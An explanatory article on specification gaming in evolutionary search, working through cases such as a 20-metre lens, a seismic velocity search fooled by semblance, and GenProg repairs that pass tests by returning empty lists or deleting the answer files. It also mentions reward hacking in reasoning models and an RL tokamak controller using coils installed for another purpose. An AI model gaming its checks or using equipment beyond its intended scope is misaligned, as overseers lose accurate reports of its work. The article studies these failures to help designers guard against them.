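# Specification gaming in evolutionary search: high-scoring solutions that break physical common sense

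## Evolutionary search and the scores that steer it

In *Human-Competitive Lens System Design with Evolution Strategies* (2007), Gagné, Beaulieu and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to design a four-lens system. The algorithm's best design focused light to a spot 23% smaller than that of the best entry by human experts in a 1990 competition. The design followed the competition's rules, but *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

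Evolutionary search is a family of optimisation methods that imitate natural selection. A computer keeps a population of candidate solutions to a problem and scores each one with an automatic measure called the fitness function. It then replaces low scorers with altered copies of the high scorers, and repeats the process for hundreds or thousands of rounds. Altenberg (2016), in *Evolutionary Computation*, contrasts this approach with engineering that constructs a solution from first principles. Researchers developed the main versions in the 1970s and 1980s, and *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things*, by Eiben and Smith, lists later successes in solar cells, drug design, aerospace and robot control.

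The same search process produced the 20-metre lens, and it was working correctly. The problem was that it had very little to guide it besides the score.

### One generation, with numbers

Suppose a designer wants a bookshelf that does not sag. The shelf must span a one-metre gap between two walls, so only the board's thickness and its depth from front to back can vary. For a given wood and length, a board's stiffness grows with its depth times the cube of its thickness, so the designer can use depth × thickness³ as the fitness function. The designer also sets one rule, that no board may be thinner than 1 cm.

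The designer chooses a representation, the encoding that the computer copies and alters. Here, it is two numbers for each board. The run starts with four random boards.

| Board | Thickness (cm) | Depth (cm) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20 | 160 |
| B | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| C | 3 | 15 | 405 |
| D | 2 | 25 | 200 |

The next step is selection. The simplest rule keeps the best two, C and D, as parents and discards the others. Crossover (also called recombination) then mixes the parents' numbers. One child gets C's thickness and D's depth, 3 by 25, and the other gets D's thickness and C's depth, 2 by 15. Mutation adds a small random amount to one number in each child. If the first child's thickness goes from 3 to 4 and the second child's depth from 15 to 18, their scores are 1,600 and 144.

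The new population consists of C, D and the two children. The best score has risen from 405 to 1,600 and the average from about 199 to 587. The second child scores lower than both its parents, but this does no harm because it will drop out in the next round.

Real runs differ mostly in size. In one of Eiben and Smith's examples, the population is 100, half of them become parents, and the next generation consists of those 50 parents and their 50 children. Their version also picks parents at random, with odds proportional to score. Under that rule, board C would have had about a 51% chance at each draw in the first round and board B about 4%. Poor candidates therefore occasionally become parents, which keeps some variety in the population.

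The shelf run has no natural stopping point. Doubling a board's depth doubles its score, but doubling its thickness multiplies the score by eight, so thicker offspring keep outscoring thinner ones. If the best board gains a centimetre each generation, the shelf is 20 metres thick after about two thousand generations, and its score is still rising.

The lottery also shows how a single high scorer takes over. In the second generation, the board that scores 1,600 already has 68% of the draws. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same risk in current systems, where language models write the candidates as programs. One program with an inflated score can be chosen as a parent so often that its trick spreads through the population and makes further search nearly meaningless.

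### Why a score is enough

Only the fitness function in that procedure had anything to do with wood. Eiben and Smith point out that just two parts of an evolutionary algorithm depend on the problem: the fitness function and the step that turns an encoded candidate into an actual one. Selection uses only the scores that the fitness function assigns to candidates.

Most optimisers need more than a score. Thibault, Gagné and colleagues (2005) explain in *Evolutionary Algorithms Applied to Lens Design* that the popular routines in optical software follow a gradient. Such a routine calculates which small change to each variable would reduce the error, takes a step in that direction, and accepts the step only if it improves the design. It therefore tends to stop at a local optimum, a design that no small change can improve, even when a much better one exists elsewhere. It also needs a gradient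 to follow, and there is none in the order of stops on a delivery route or in the text of a computer program, where changing one character can break a working program.

Evolutionary search treats the scoring step as a black box that takes in a candidate and returns a number. It needs only two other things, a way to make altered copies of candidates and some tendency for similar candidates to have similar scores. Without that tendency, breeding from the highest scorers would be no better than guessing.

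Eiben and Smith add that searching with a population is less likely than other methods to get stuck in a poor region. Even so, Antonov, Tukker and colleagues (2026) report in *Lens-descriptor guided evolutionary algorithm for optimization of complex optical systems* that standard lens optimisers, including evolutionary ones, often converge on a single local optimum.

Evolutionary search appeals to designers because it isn't constrained by an expert's habits. NASA's ST5 spacecraft carried an evolved antenna, which Eiben and Smith describe as the first computer-evolved hardware in space. The usual way to design such an antenna is slow and relies heavily on expert knowledge. The algorithm generated and tested thousands of new designs, many with odd structures that an expert would have been unlikely to draw. But an expert's habits are partly prejudice and partly knowledge, and the search starts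 without either.

The candidates a search can reach depend on its representation. Altenberg calls the set of all possible candidates the search space. The two-number shelf can have a board 20 metres thick, but it can never acquire a bracket in the middle, however useful that would be, because no pair of numbers encodes one.

A search that works from scores alone needs a great many of them. Thibault and colleagues estimate that hard problems take millions, if not billions, of evaluations, with no guarantee of convergence. Nobody can build a million shelves and load them with books, so the score has to be easy to compute, and this is usually why it differs from the goal.

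### The goal, the proxy and the constraints

The designer's intended goal is a shelf that holds books, fits in the room and costs a reasonable amount. The formula for stiffness is a proxy, a measure used in place of the goal because a computer can calculate it quickly. The minimum thickness of 1 cm is a written constraint. An unwritten constraint is a requirement that anyone competent takes for granted and nobody put into the search, such as that the board should be thinner than the room is tall.

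Lehman and colleagues, whose paper collects first-hand stories from researchers in the field, think this is the usual way evolutionary search surprises the people who run it. Experimenters overestimate how well a score captures what they want, and some solutions are so ridiculous that experts don't think to rule them out.

Other constraints are left out because they are hard to write down. Thibault and colleagues say that the shape of a lens is difficult to put into numbers and has more to do with the designer's personal feeling. Sometimes the people who set a problem do not need the constraint. *Monochromatic quartet explained* (1992), discussing another solution to the 1990 lens competition, notes that the competition did not require a practical design.

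In 1994, the computer scientist Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, hoping they would discover ways of moving over land. According to Lehman and colleagues, the fitness function was a creature's average speed along the ground over ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and to fall over, and some somersaulted on the way down to get a little further. Speed was the proxy for locomotion, and the unwritten constraint was that a creature should move by its own effort. Sims fixed this by giving each creature time to settle before measuring its movement.

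The case also suggests why exploits, meaning candidates that score well through such a gap, are so common. Falling requires only height, so it is simpler than walking, which requires limbs and a controller that moves them in the right order. Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing what the experimenter wanted. A search that works by small random changes tends to find the simpler solution first.

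Biological evolution does not have this problem. Eiben and Smith note that fitness in nature is observed afterwards, from which organisms survived and reproduced. In an evolutionary algorithm, someone has to define fitness in advance, and that definition drives selection.

### Specification gaming

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition of the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Its first example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A robot arm was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. A fuller specification would have required the top face to be above the bottom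 face and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block, but it is easy to forget one of these conditions.

"Reward hacking" is closely related to specification gaming, and usage of the terms varies. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" only for models that learn to exploit a faulty reward during training, and studies specification gaming in models already in use. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) also applies "reward hacking" to evolutionary search, and calls it a frequent failure in experiments with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model rewrites the candidate programs. The definition from Krakovna and colleagues is broad enough to cover all of these. The general principle is Goodhart's law, which states that a measure stops being a reliable guide to what people care about once they optimise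 hard for it.

When an optimiser games its objective, the optimiser has worked and the fault is in the specification. The shelf algorithm was given depth × thickness³ as its objective and raised it as high as it could, so the 20-metre board was not the result of a bug in the mutation code. Krakovna and colleagues make the same point about reinforcement learning. They count the simulator or training environment as part of the specification, along with the reward, so a false assumption about physics is also a specification error.

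A better optimiser can therefore give a worse answer. After a single generation, the best board was 4 cm thick and 25 cm deep, which is a good shelf. A designer who had stopped there would not have noticed that the fitness function was badly wrong. Krakovna and colleagues expect correct specification to matter more as algorithms improve, since a weaker algorithm may miss the intricate exploit and produce something closer to what its designer meant.

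A strange solution is not necessarily an exploit. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped block at one end of a spectrum of surprising solutions and AlphaGo's Move 37 at the other. That move surprised human experts and proved pivotal in a game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol. They say there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of surprise apart. They also ask whether one could build systems that correct a designer's false assumptions instead of exploiting them. A plain evolutionary algorithm cannot make such corrections, because it selects solutions using the score that contains the mistake.

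### When the search is for a cause

A carpenter asked to build the shelf would reject the 20-metre board. Some searches look for a fact about the world instead of a design, and a bad answer can go unnoticed much longer because nobody has to build it.

An inverse problem involves inferring causes from measurements. Calculating a board's stiffness from its dimensions is the forward problem, and it has one answer. The inverse problem is to infer the dimensions of a hidden board from its measured stiffness, say 200 in the units of the table. An evolutionary search can try to find them. Eiben and Smith describe the standard kind of fitness function for fitting a model to data, which adds up the differences between a candidate's predictions and the data and gives higher fitness to smaller totals.

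Board D, 2 cm thick and 25 cm deep, fits the measurement exactly and gets a perfect score. So does a board 1 cm thick and two metres deep, and so does a strip 5 cm thick and 1.6 cm deep, which is too shallow to hold a book. Anyone who has seen a bookshelf will pick D, but they are relying on experience of shelves that the measurement does not include.

More data, such as the board's weight, would help. The weight is proportional to depth times thickness, and if that product is 50, only board D fits both measurements. But if each measurement could be off by 10%, the thickness could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 2.2 cm, and the depth from about 20 to 30 cm. This problem has only two unknowns and two clean measurements. Realistic inverse problems can have hundreds of unknowns, and errors in one can cancel errors in another, so very different causes predict nearly the same data.

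Agreement with the data is therefore another proxy, in this case for the truth of the explanation. A search that maximises agreement gives a plausible explanation and an absurd one the same score if they fit equally well, and it selects the absurd one if that fits the noise slightly better. Geophysicists face this problem when they infer underground rock layers from the echoes of controlled explosions, and they cannot dig up the whole site to check.

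## A worked case: inferring rock layers from echoes

In the late 1990s the computer scientist Marc Schoenauer and a doctoral student, F. Mansanne, were developing a method of oil prospecting with the French Petroleum Institute. The group tested the method on artificial data, for which it already had the correct map of the underground rock. The evolutionary search returned maps that scored higher than the correct one. Schoenauer and Sebag (2002), in *Using Domain Knowledge in Evolutionary System Identification*, remark that even a beginner in geophysics would have rejected these maps.

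### From echoes to velocities

Oil has no physical property that lets prospectors detect it from a distance, so they look for rock structures that could have trapped it. They set off an explosion near the surface, and wherever the waves cross from one kind of rock into another, some of their energy bounces back. Receivers on the surface record the changing pressure. Each recording is called a trace, or seismogram.

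A trace gives the time of an echo but not the distance it travelled. An echo that returns after two seconds comes from 2.5 km down if the waves travel at 2.5 km/s, and from 3 km down if they travel at 3 km/s. Singh's 2006 doctoral thesis, *Application des algorithmes évolutionnaires à la détermination de modèles de vitesse*, which Schoenauer supervised, gives speeds from 1.5 km/s in water to 6 km/s or more in compact sedimentary rock. Using the wrong speeds badly distorts the picture of the underground, and Singh points to the enormous cost of drilling into structures that are not there.

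The group therefore had to find the wave velocity at every point in a vertical slice of ground. Schoenauer and Sebag describe this inverse problem as highly irregular, with many local optima, which is why geophysicists had long used evolutionary algorithms on it.

### Rock as a mosaic of cells

Earlier evolutionary work either fixed the layout of the rock in advance and searched only for the velocities, or described the ground with smooth mathematical curves. In *Non-parametric identification of geological models*, Schoenauer, Ehinger and Braunschweig (1998) wanted to avoid assumptions about the layout. They used Voronoi diagrams rather than giving every point its own velocity, which would take 40,000 numbers for a grid 200 points wide and 200 deep. Singh estimates that a Voronoi diagram can describe such a slice with a few dozen points.

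A Voronoi diagram divides a region among a set of points called sites, and every location belongs to the cell of its nearest site. A candidate in this search was a list of sites, each with a horizontal position, a depth and a velocity. All the rock in a cell had the velocity of its site, so 30 sites needed only 90 numbers. Mutations could add or delete a site, move one slightly, or change its velocity. For crossover, the computer drew a random line across both parents and exchanged the sites on one side of it, which kept most neighbouring cells together.

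The border between two cells runs halfway between their sites, at right angles to the line that joins them. It is therefore always straight, and every cell is a polygon, or a polyhedron in three dimensions. If one site is 1 km directly above another, the border between them is horizontal, like the boundary between two flat beds of rock. If the lower site moves half a kilometre sideways, the border tilts by about 27 degrees. A random scatter of sites produces angular blocks, so flat layers need carefully lined-up sites.

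This is the source of the "piles of polyhedral rocks" in the 2018 collection by Lehman and colleagues, which made the case widely known. The straight edges came from the encoding, and even a good map would have had them. The arrangement of the velocities was the absurd part. Nothing in the encoding or the mutations tied a cell's velocity to those of its neighbours. Velocity generally increases with depth, but if five stacked cells take their velocities independently at random, the chance that they increase from top to bottom is 1 in 120. Unless the score favoured sensible arrangements, the search was unlikely to produce one.

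### Two ways to score a map

The more direct score was the least-squares misfit. To calculate it, the computer simulates the explosion in the candidate's rock by solving the wave equation, subtracts the recorded pressure from the simulated pressure at every receiver and every moment, and adds up the squares of the differences. This is slow, and each explosion, or shot, needs a separate simulation.

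The other score, semblance, compares echoes from the same patch of rock recorded by several pairs of source and receiver, and needs no simulated explosion. The computer moves each recorded echo back to the depth implied by the candidate's velocities, a step geophysicists call migration. For one point on the surface, this gives a row of traces called an image gather, in which each trace shows the same rock at a different offset (the distance between source and receiver). As Singh puts it, there is only one Earth, so with the correct velocities all the traces must show a reflector at the same depth.

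Suppose seismic waves travel through the rock at a uniform 2.5 km/s and a flat reflector lies 2.5 km down. Three candidate velocities would place the reflector at the following depths.

| Candidate velocity (km/s) | Depth at zero offset (km) | Depth at 1 km offset (km) | Depth at 2 km offset (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.98 | 1.91 |
| 2.5 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 3.0 | 3.00 | 3.02 | 3.07 |

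The reflector is flat only when the velocity is correct. It curves upwards with offset if the velocity is too low and downwards if it is too high.

Semblance turns this flatness into a number. If a₁ to a_N are the amplitudes of the N traces at one depth, then

S = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N)² / [N × (a₁² + a₂² + … + a_N²)]

The top line adds the traces and then squares the total, so peaks that coincide reinforce each other, and a peak that meets a trough cancels it. The bottom line squares each trace before adding, which gives the total energy whether or not the traces line up. The factor N scales the result so that N identical traces give exactly 1. Complete cancellation gives 0. *A Semblance-based Microseismic Event Detector for DAS Data* (2023) describes 1 as perfect coherence and 0 as no coherence.

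*Extending the Width of Short Aperture Data by Data-Driven Extrapolation* (2025) includes an example in which eight traces carry the same pulse, but noise has reversed the sign of two. If every pulse has an amplitude of 1, the sum is 6 − 2 = 4, and the semblance is 16 / (8 × 8) = 0.25. Eight traces of pure random noise would have an average semblance of about 1/8. In practice, programs sum the numerator and denominator separately over a short window of neighbouring depths before dividing, to make the result steadier.

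Doubling every amplitude leaves S unchanged, so S does not measure the strength of an echo. The formula also leaves out the depth of the reflector, so a gather that is flat at the wrong depth scores as well as one that is flat at the right depth.

The geophysicists had good reasons to recommend semblance. Schoenauer and Sebag say it takes about a tenth as much computation as solving the wave equation. They trace the criterion to a 1969 paper by Taner and Koehler and note that an earlier genetic search had used it successfully on a one-dimensional profile from the North Sea. The experts on the project also considered it more robust than least squares.

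### Maps that beat the correct one

The least-squares score had worked in 1998 on coarsely divided models of the ground, but it required far too much computation on realistic ones. When the group moved to Picrocol, a realistic artificial model from the French Petroleum Institute, it switched to semblance, with what Schoenauer and Sebag call "disastrous results". Some completely unrealistic maps had better semblance than the map used to generate the data. One typical fault was a low-velocity layer sandwiched between two layers of very high velocity.

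Mansanne, Carrère and colleagues (1999) reported the failure in *Evolutionary Algorithms as Fitness Function Debuggers*. Lehman and colleagues quote the paper's statement that nobody with "even the smallest experience in seismic data" could mistake such maps for a solution.

A search can give a bad result because it stopped too early or because the score rewards the wrong thing, and on real recordings it is hard to tell which. Here the correct map was available and could be scored for comparison. The best candidate had a higher semblance than the correct map, so even a search that always found the highest score would have returned a different map. If the best candidate had scored lower than the correct map, a larger population or a longer run might have closed the gap. A gradient search that started close to the correct map might have done better, but only by getting stuck nearby.

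Geophysicists had mostly used this three-decade-old criterion for much narrower choices, which may explain why such a large flaw had survived. *Massively Scaling Seismic Processing on Sunway TaihuLight Supercomputer* (2019) describes routine processing, in which a program tries one velocity after another on a group of traces and keeps the one with the highest semblance. Singh ran a similar test on a flat reflector in uniform rock, scaling the velocity up and down, and semblance peaked sharply at the correct value. In tests like these, every alternative is a sensible model with one number wrong. The evolutionary search could change dozens of velocities independently, and most of the combinations it could reach were ones no geophysicist would have thought to score.

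Schoenauer and Sebag draw a similar lesson, that some widely accepted objective functions depend on unwritten constraints.

### Why alignment cannot tell the models apart

A calculation with a single reflector shows how a sandwich can produce a flat gather. For flat layers and small offsets, the travel time t of an echo follows a simple formula:

t² = t₀² + x²/V²

Here x is the offset, t₀ is the travel time at zero offset, and V is the root-mean-square velocity, which is the square root of the average squared layer velocity, weighted by the time the wave spends in each layer. The depth of the reflector is the one-way travel time multiplied by the ordinary average velocity. Two models with the same V can therefore align the echoes equally well but have different average velocities, and so place the reflector at different depths.

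Suppose a wave takes one second to reach the reflector, travelling through rock at 2.0 km/s for half that time and at 3.0 km/s for the other half. The table compares this correct model with a stack of layers whose wave speeds alternate between 1.5 and 3.28 km/s.

| | Correct model | Alternating stack |
|---|---|---|
| Velocities, with half the time in each (km/s) | 2.0 and 3.0 | 1.5 and 3.28 |
| Root-mean-square velocity (km/s) | √((4 + 9)/2) = 2.55 | √((2.25 + 10.76)/2) = 2.55 |
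| Echo time at zero offset (s) | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| Echo time at 2 km offset, by the formula (s) | 2.148 | 2.148 |
| Ordinary average velocity (km/s) | 2.50 | 2.39 |
| Depth of reflector (km) | 2.50 | 2.39 |

Both models predict the same echo times, so migration lines up the traces equally well with either, but the alternating stack places them about 110 m too shallow. Only the total travel time at each velocity matters, so one thick slow layer would give the same result as fifty thin ones. The slow beds have a velocity of 1.5 km/s, the speed of sound in water, yet they lie two kilometres down between beds of fast rock.

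The formula is an approximation, and at larger offsets the two models give noticeably different echo times. Tracing the rays exactly shows a difference of about 1.5 milliseconds at an offset of 2 km. For a wave of 25 cycles per second, this is only 4% of a cycle, too little to spoil the alignment. At 4 km the difference is about 15 milliseconds, more than a third of a cycle, and the stack's gather would visibly bend. *Automatic Interpretative Image-Focusing Analysis* (2022) shows how much semblance depends on the range of angles in the data. The semblance peaks formed a tight trend when the data covered a full range, but they smeared out when the range was limited, and the velocity corrections read from them were inaccurate.

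Longer offsets would show that this particular stack is wrong, but the search could adjust it. If the wave spends about a quarter of its time at 1.5 km/s and the rest at 2.82 km/s, its echo time differs from the correct one by only about 1 millisecond, even at an offset of 4 km. The reflector is now only 17 m too shallow, but the stack still contains a layer as slow as water. Extra reflectors also help only partly. Each one determines the root-mean-square velocity down to its own depth, but not how the velocities vary between it and the next.

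This explains why an absurd model can tie with the correct one, but not why it would win. The absurd models probably won because even the correct model scores below a perfect 1. Migration is approximate and neighbouring echoes overlap, so the correct velocities still give slightly ragged gathers. Among the huge number of models that almost tie with the correct one, a few will happen to give straighter gathers.

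### Alternating the cheap score with the expensive one

The least-squares score can rule out a sandwich for reasons unrelated to alignment. If the rocks have equal density, a wave crossing between layers with wave speeds of 1.5 and 3.28 km/s reflects about 37% of its amplitude, compared with 20% at the boundary between 2.0 and 3.0 km/s. A simulated explosion above the alternating stack would therefore produce a series of strong echoes that are missing from the real recordings. Semblance does not measure this mismatch, because the calculation only rearranges the echoes that the receivers recorded.

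Running a wave simulation for every candidate would have taken too much computation, so the group alternated between the scores. The search ran for 5 to 10 generations on semblance, then 2 to 5 on least squares, and then returned to semblance. The group also used more shots as the run went on, so the early stages needed fewer simulations.

The search no longer returned the weird maps. On part of the Picrocol model, which the group divided into an 80 by 70 mesh, the best results had an average velocity error of about 12%, and the error was below 5% in three quarters of the area. The experts found this very encouraging, but for the average to reach 12%, the error in the remaining quarter must have averaged at least 33%.

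These results took 20,000 evaluations of each score and 200 hours of computing, or 36 seconds for each pair of evaluations. If the ten-to-one ratio in computing time held throughout, the wave simulation took about 33 of those seconds. Using least squares for all 40,000 evaluations would have taken about 360 hours, so alternation saved a little under half the time.

The method works because a candidate's descendants have to survive under both scores. A sandwich can multiply while selection uses semblance, but it falls to the bottom of the ranking once selection switches to least squares. A model that exploited the least-squares score would be at the same disadvantage in the next semblance phase, unless its gathers also happened to be flat. Schoenauer and Sebag report no such exploit, but least squares does have a weakness. Seismic waves oscillate, so a simulated echo that arrives one full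 cycle late still matches the recorded one almost peak for peak. A search can therefore get stuck at the wrong velocity, and changing the score can help it move on.

The length of each phase matters because exploits can spread quickly. Suppose the best half of a population of 100 candidates survive and have one child each. The descendants of a single exploit can then double in number every generation and fill the population in about seven. If the semblance phase runs much longer than that, the least-squares phase may have only sandwiches to choose from. A single least-squares check at the end of a semblance run has the same drawback, since it can reject every finalist without supplying a better one. Stopping a run at the end of a least-squares phase also makes sense, because new exploits of semblance will not have had time to spread.

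Adding the two scores for every candidate would test for both kinds of exploit at once, but each evaluation would then need a wave simulation.

Alternation cannot remove a wrong model that does well on both scores. Both scores use the same recordings, and in parts of the ground that the waves never reach, one velocity fits as well as another. Lomax and Snieder, writing about genetic algorithms in geophysics, warn that many such inverse problems may have a large number of distinct, acceptable solutions. They recommend using the search to find large sets of these solutions. The Picrocol test was also favourable to least squares because the recordings came from a simulation. Recordings from real ground contain noise and physical effects that a simulation omits, and a search can lower its misfit by distorting the modelled rock to imitate them.

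The repair also added no geological knowledge to the search. Schoenauer and Sebag still wanted to rule out large jumps in velocity between neighbouring blocks and low velocities deep underground, but they found such rules very difficult to include. Singh, whose later work built geological knowledge into the candidates, explains that one reason is that velocity often does not increase with depth in the regions that interest prospectors.

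## Checking what a fitness score leaves out

The Picrocol group could tell that its score was at fault because it had the correct map and could score that too. Most people who run a search have no correct answer to score, but they can score a few terrible ones. If the shelf designer had entered a board 20 metres thick and 25 cm deep, the formula would have returned 200 billion, against 405 for the best board in the first population. The designer could have done this check in a minute, before starting the search.

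The hard part of checking a fitness score is thinking of terrible answers to test it on. Lehman and colleagues advise people who use evolutionary search to take an adversarial view of their own design decisions. Most of the failures they collected involve a kind of candidate that someone could have built by hand and scored before the run, which gives a specific way to follow this advice.

### Quantities without a limit

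A designer can begin by listing everything a candidate can vary or use up, with the smallest and largest values a competent person would accept for each. If a quantity has no limit in the code and no penalty in the score, the search will push it as far as that helps the score.

The 20-metre lens came from a gap of this kind. According to *MQUARTET.LEN*, a page from the optical software company Lambda Research, entrants in the 1990 contest had to design the best lens with a focal length of 100 mm, a speed of f/3 and a field of 15 degrees, using four elements of one type of glass. The page's summary of the task gives no maximum length. The top five of the 44 entries were essentially the same design, and Gagné and colleagues recall that experts believed the best entries were global optima, meaning that no better design existed.

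The score was the size of the blurred spot that a lens makes from a point of light. Gagné and colleagues report 0.00167 mm for their best evolved design and 0.00218 mm for the best human entry. They add that the evolved system is 23 metres long, 230 times its focal length.

In Lehman and colleagues' version of the story, one lens is over 20 metres thick, which is possible in a 23-metre system if a single piece of glass takes up most of it. They also write that the evolved design beat two earlier families of designs by a factor of two, but the improvement was smaller than that. The evolved spot was a third smaller than the second family's best, which measured 0.00250 mm, and 23% smaller than the winner's. Thibault and colleagues, writing about the same designs in 2005, call the evolved solutions only slightly better than the experts'. They report a factor of almost two for a different lens,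 and Lehman and colleagues probably merged the two results in their 2018 account.

The contest didn't set a maximum length, and the fix is to add one. The team's other lens, commissioned for a real imaging system, had size limits. The specification allowed less than 44 mm from the front of the lens to the detector and elements no wider than 30 mm. An expert produced a design in about 40 hours. The evolutionary search also met the specification, and its blur spot was about half the size of the expert's.

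This time the search limited the lens's length but not its sensitivity to manufacturing errors. Thibault and colleagues simulated 20 manufactured copies of each design, with small random errors such as 0.1 mm in the thickness of an element. They estimated that 90% of lenses made to the expert's design would have a blur spot under 32 micrometres, compared with 63 micrometres for the evolved design, so the evolved lens's advantage had become a disadvantage of the same size. Twenty copies is a small sample, but the effects of single errors point the same way. The most damaging one roughly doubled the expert's blur spot and made the evolved lens's spot 16 times larger. The team proposed adding manufacturing tolerances to the score as another objective.

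A list of quantities therefore has to include the errors that will arise between the design and the finished object, as well as the equipment that a candidate can use. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reinforcement-learning controller for a tokamak, a fusion reactor that confines hot plasma with magnetic coils. The controller's task was to keep the plasma stable, and it surprised the physicists by doing so with coils that engineers had installed for another purpose. This put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. Nobody had thought to forbid it because no engineer would have used those coils. After the physicists asked the team not to do it again, the team removed the coils from the controller's available actions, and the retrained controller kept the plasma stable without them.

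Scores based on running totals need limits, just as scores based on size do. In another case from Dharna and colleagues, software agents fighting battles in the game StarCraft II earned reward for damaging enemy units. One type of enemy has shields that grow back, so the agents could keep earning reward by damaging it repeatedly. They learned to wait for the shields to recover and then attack again instead of finishing the fight. A cap on the damage counted for each enemy would have removed the incentive.

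### States the formula was never meant to cover

A formula can be accurate wherever people have tested it and badly wrong elsewhere. Lehman and colleagues describe how the computer scientist William Punch and a group of physicists searched for a new low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms similar to the buckyball, a hollow cage of 60 atoms. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms, and the search scored each arrangement by the energy calculated from that model. It returned arrangements with very low calculated energy in which all the atoms sat at the same point in space.

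The physicists asked why the algorithm had broken the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the physics model allowed atoms to occupy the same point. Both questions were reasonable. People usually test an energy model on arrangements that could exist, where no two atoms coincide.

The anecdote does not name the model, but a textbook formula called the Buckingham potential shows how such a hole can arise. It gives the energy of two atoms that are not chemically bonded. In one version, with r as the distance between the atoms divided by their ideal distance,

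E = e^(12(1 − r)) − 2/r⁶

The first term represents repulsion and the second attraction. One unit of energy is the amount needed to pull the pair apart from their ideal distance.

| Distance (fraction of ideal) | Energy |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | −1 |
| 0.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 275 |
| 0.25 | −89 |
| 0.2 | −16,485 |

Down to half the ideal distance, squeezing the atoms together takes more and more energy, as a physicist would expect. But the repulsion can never exceed about 163,000, while the attraction grows without limit as r approaches zero. Very close atoms therefore get an enormous negative energy, which scores very well in a search for low energy.

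Ordinary use might never reveal this. A gradient method that starts from a sensible arrangement moves downhill and settles near a distance of 1, because a barrier about 1,700 units high keeps it from reaching the hole. A mutation that moves an atom to a random place can put it on the far side of the barrier in one step. Similarly, geophysicists had mostly tried semblance on sensible models of the ground.

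A researcher can check the formula by writing down its tested range and then scoring a few candidates well outside it. For carbon, these would include two atoms at the same point, all the atoms at the same point, and atoms spread very far apart. If any of them scores better than a known good structure, the formula needs a guard against such candidates.

Deciding how much a guard should reject takes judgement. The physicists patched their model so that atoms could not coincide, but the next run again produced very low energies, this time by violating a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. A rule that rejected everything outside the tested range might have caught both violations, but it might also have rejected the new kind of structure they were hoping to find. A compromise is to let such candidates breed only after they pass a slower, more reliable calculation.

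### Scores earned without the behaviour

When the goal is for a candidate to do something, the designer can test the fitness score on one that does nothing. Karl Sims, for example, scored his falling creatures on their average speed over ten seconds. A plain upright pole with no working muscles would move its centre sideways by half its height as it toppled, so a 10-metre pole would average 0.5 metres per second and a 20-metre pole would average 1. Scoring the pole would have shown a designer that falling raises the score, and that it does so more for taller creatures. The settling time that Sims added removes this reward, since a pole that is already lying on the ground scores zero.

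Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work with a different simulator, wanted creatures that could jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached during the test. This produced some real jumpers, about 15 cm tall, which got about 7 cm off the ground. It also produced tall towers that stood still, because their centre of gravity was already high.

For his second score, Krcah took the block that was closest to the ground at the start and measured how far from the ground it got. A tower's lowest block never leaves the ground, so towers now scored nothing. Then some very tall creatures appeared with scores nearly ten times better. Krcah watched them and saw that each was made of a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung up into the air as the body turned over.

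Lehman and colleagues do not report a third score. The table shows the results of applying two possible ones, along with Krcah's, to three rough examples: a 15 cm creature that jumps 7 cm, a tower 1 metre tall, and a top-heavy pole of the same height that somersaults.

| Score (cm) | Jumper | Tower | Somersaulter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest height of the centre of gravity | 14.5 | 50 | about 90 |
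| Greatest height of the block that started lowest | 7 | 0 | up to 100 |
| Rise of the centre of gravity above its starting height | 7 | 0 | near 0 |
| Gap between the ground and whichever part is lowest at that moment | 7 | 0 | near 0 |

Either of the measures in the last two rows would have ranked the jumper first, but a creature can score well on either without jumping. A creature that starts folded up can raise its centre of gravity by standing, and a tall one can open a gap beneath itself by snatching up its legs. Requiring both a rise and a gap is better, though a creature could still satisfy both by standing up and then tucking in its legs. It is then simpler to limit the creature's height so that this trick scores lower than a good jump.

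In experiments where the behaviour is a decision instead of a movement, the equivalent of the motionless pole is a candidate that cannot see. Lehman and colleagues describe a study in which simulated animals had to learn during their lives which objects were food and which were poison. Some of the best performers had almost no connections in their neural networks and ignored most of their sensory input. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so an animal could choose correctly by reversing whatever had happened last time. Randomising the order solved the problem. Someone could have found the problem before the run by disconnecting the inputs of a hand-made candidate and trying a few fixed patterns.

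### Empty and missing outputs

A score usually comes from a program that reads another program's output, and whoever writes the scoring program tends to assume there will be output to read. GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to the code. Its fitness function counts the tests that a candidate repair passes.

Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. Their tests checked that the numbers in the output were in order. Lehman and colleagues report that GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, and the tests accepted it because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

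The missing constraint was that the output should contain the numbers from the input. A sound test checks that the output is in order and that each number appears as often in the output as in the input. Checking only the order and the length would not be enough, because the output 1, 1, 1 would pass for the input 3, 1, 2.

Another GenProg experiment scored programs on the difference between their output and a set of correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although the programs were still obviously broken. One of them had deleted the files with the correct answers. The test function gave a perfect score when the files were missing, so other candidates got perfect scores too. Selection can't favour better programs once every candidate has the same score.

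Scores that measure error are especially easy to game, because the best possible error is zero, which is also the sum of an empty list of differences. For example, a least-squares misfit calculated from no recordings is zero, which counts as a perfect fit. The evaluator should therefore give a missing file or an empty output the worst possible score. It should also keep the correct answers where candidates cannot change them.

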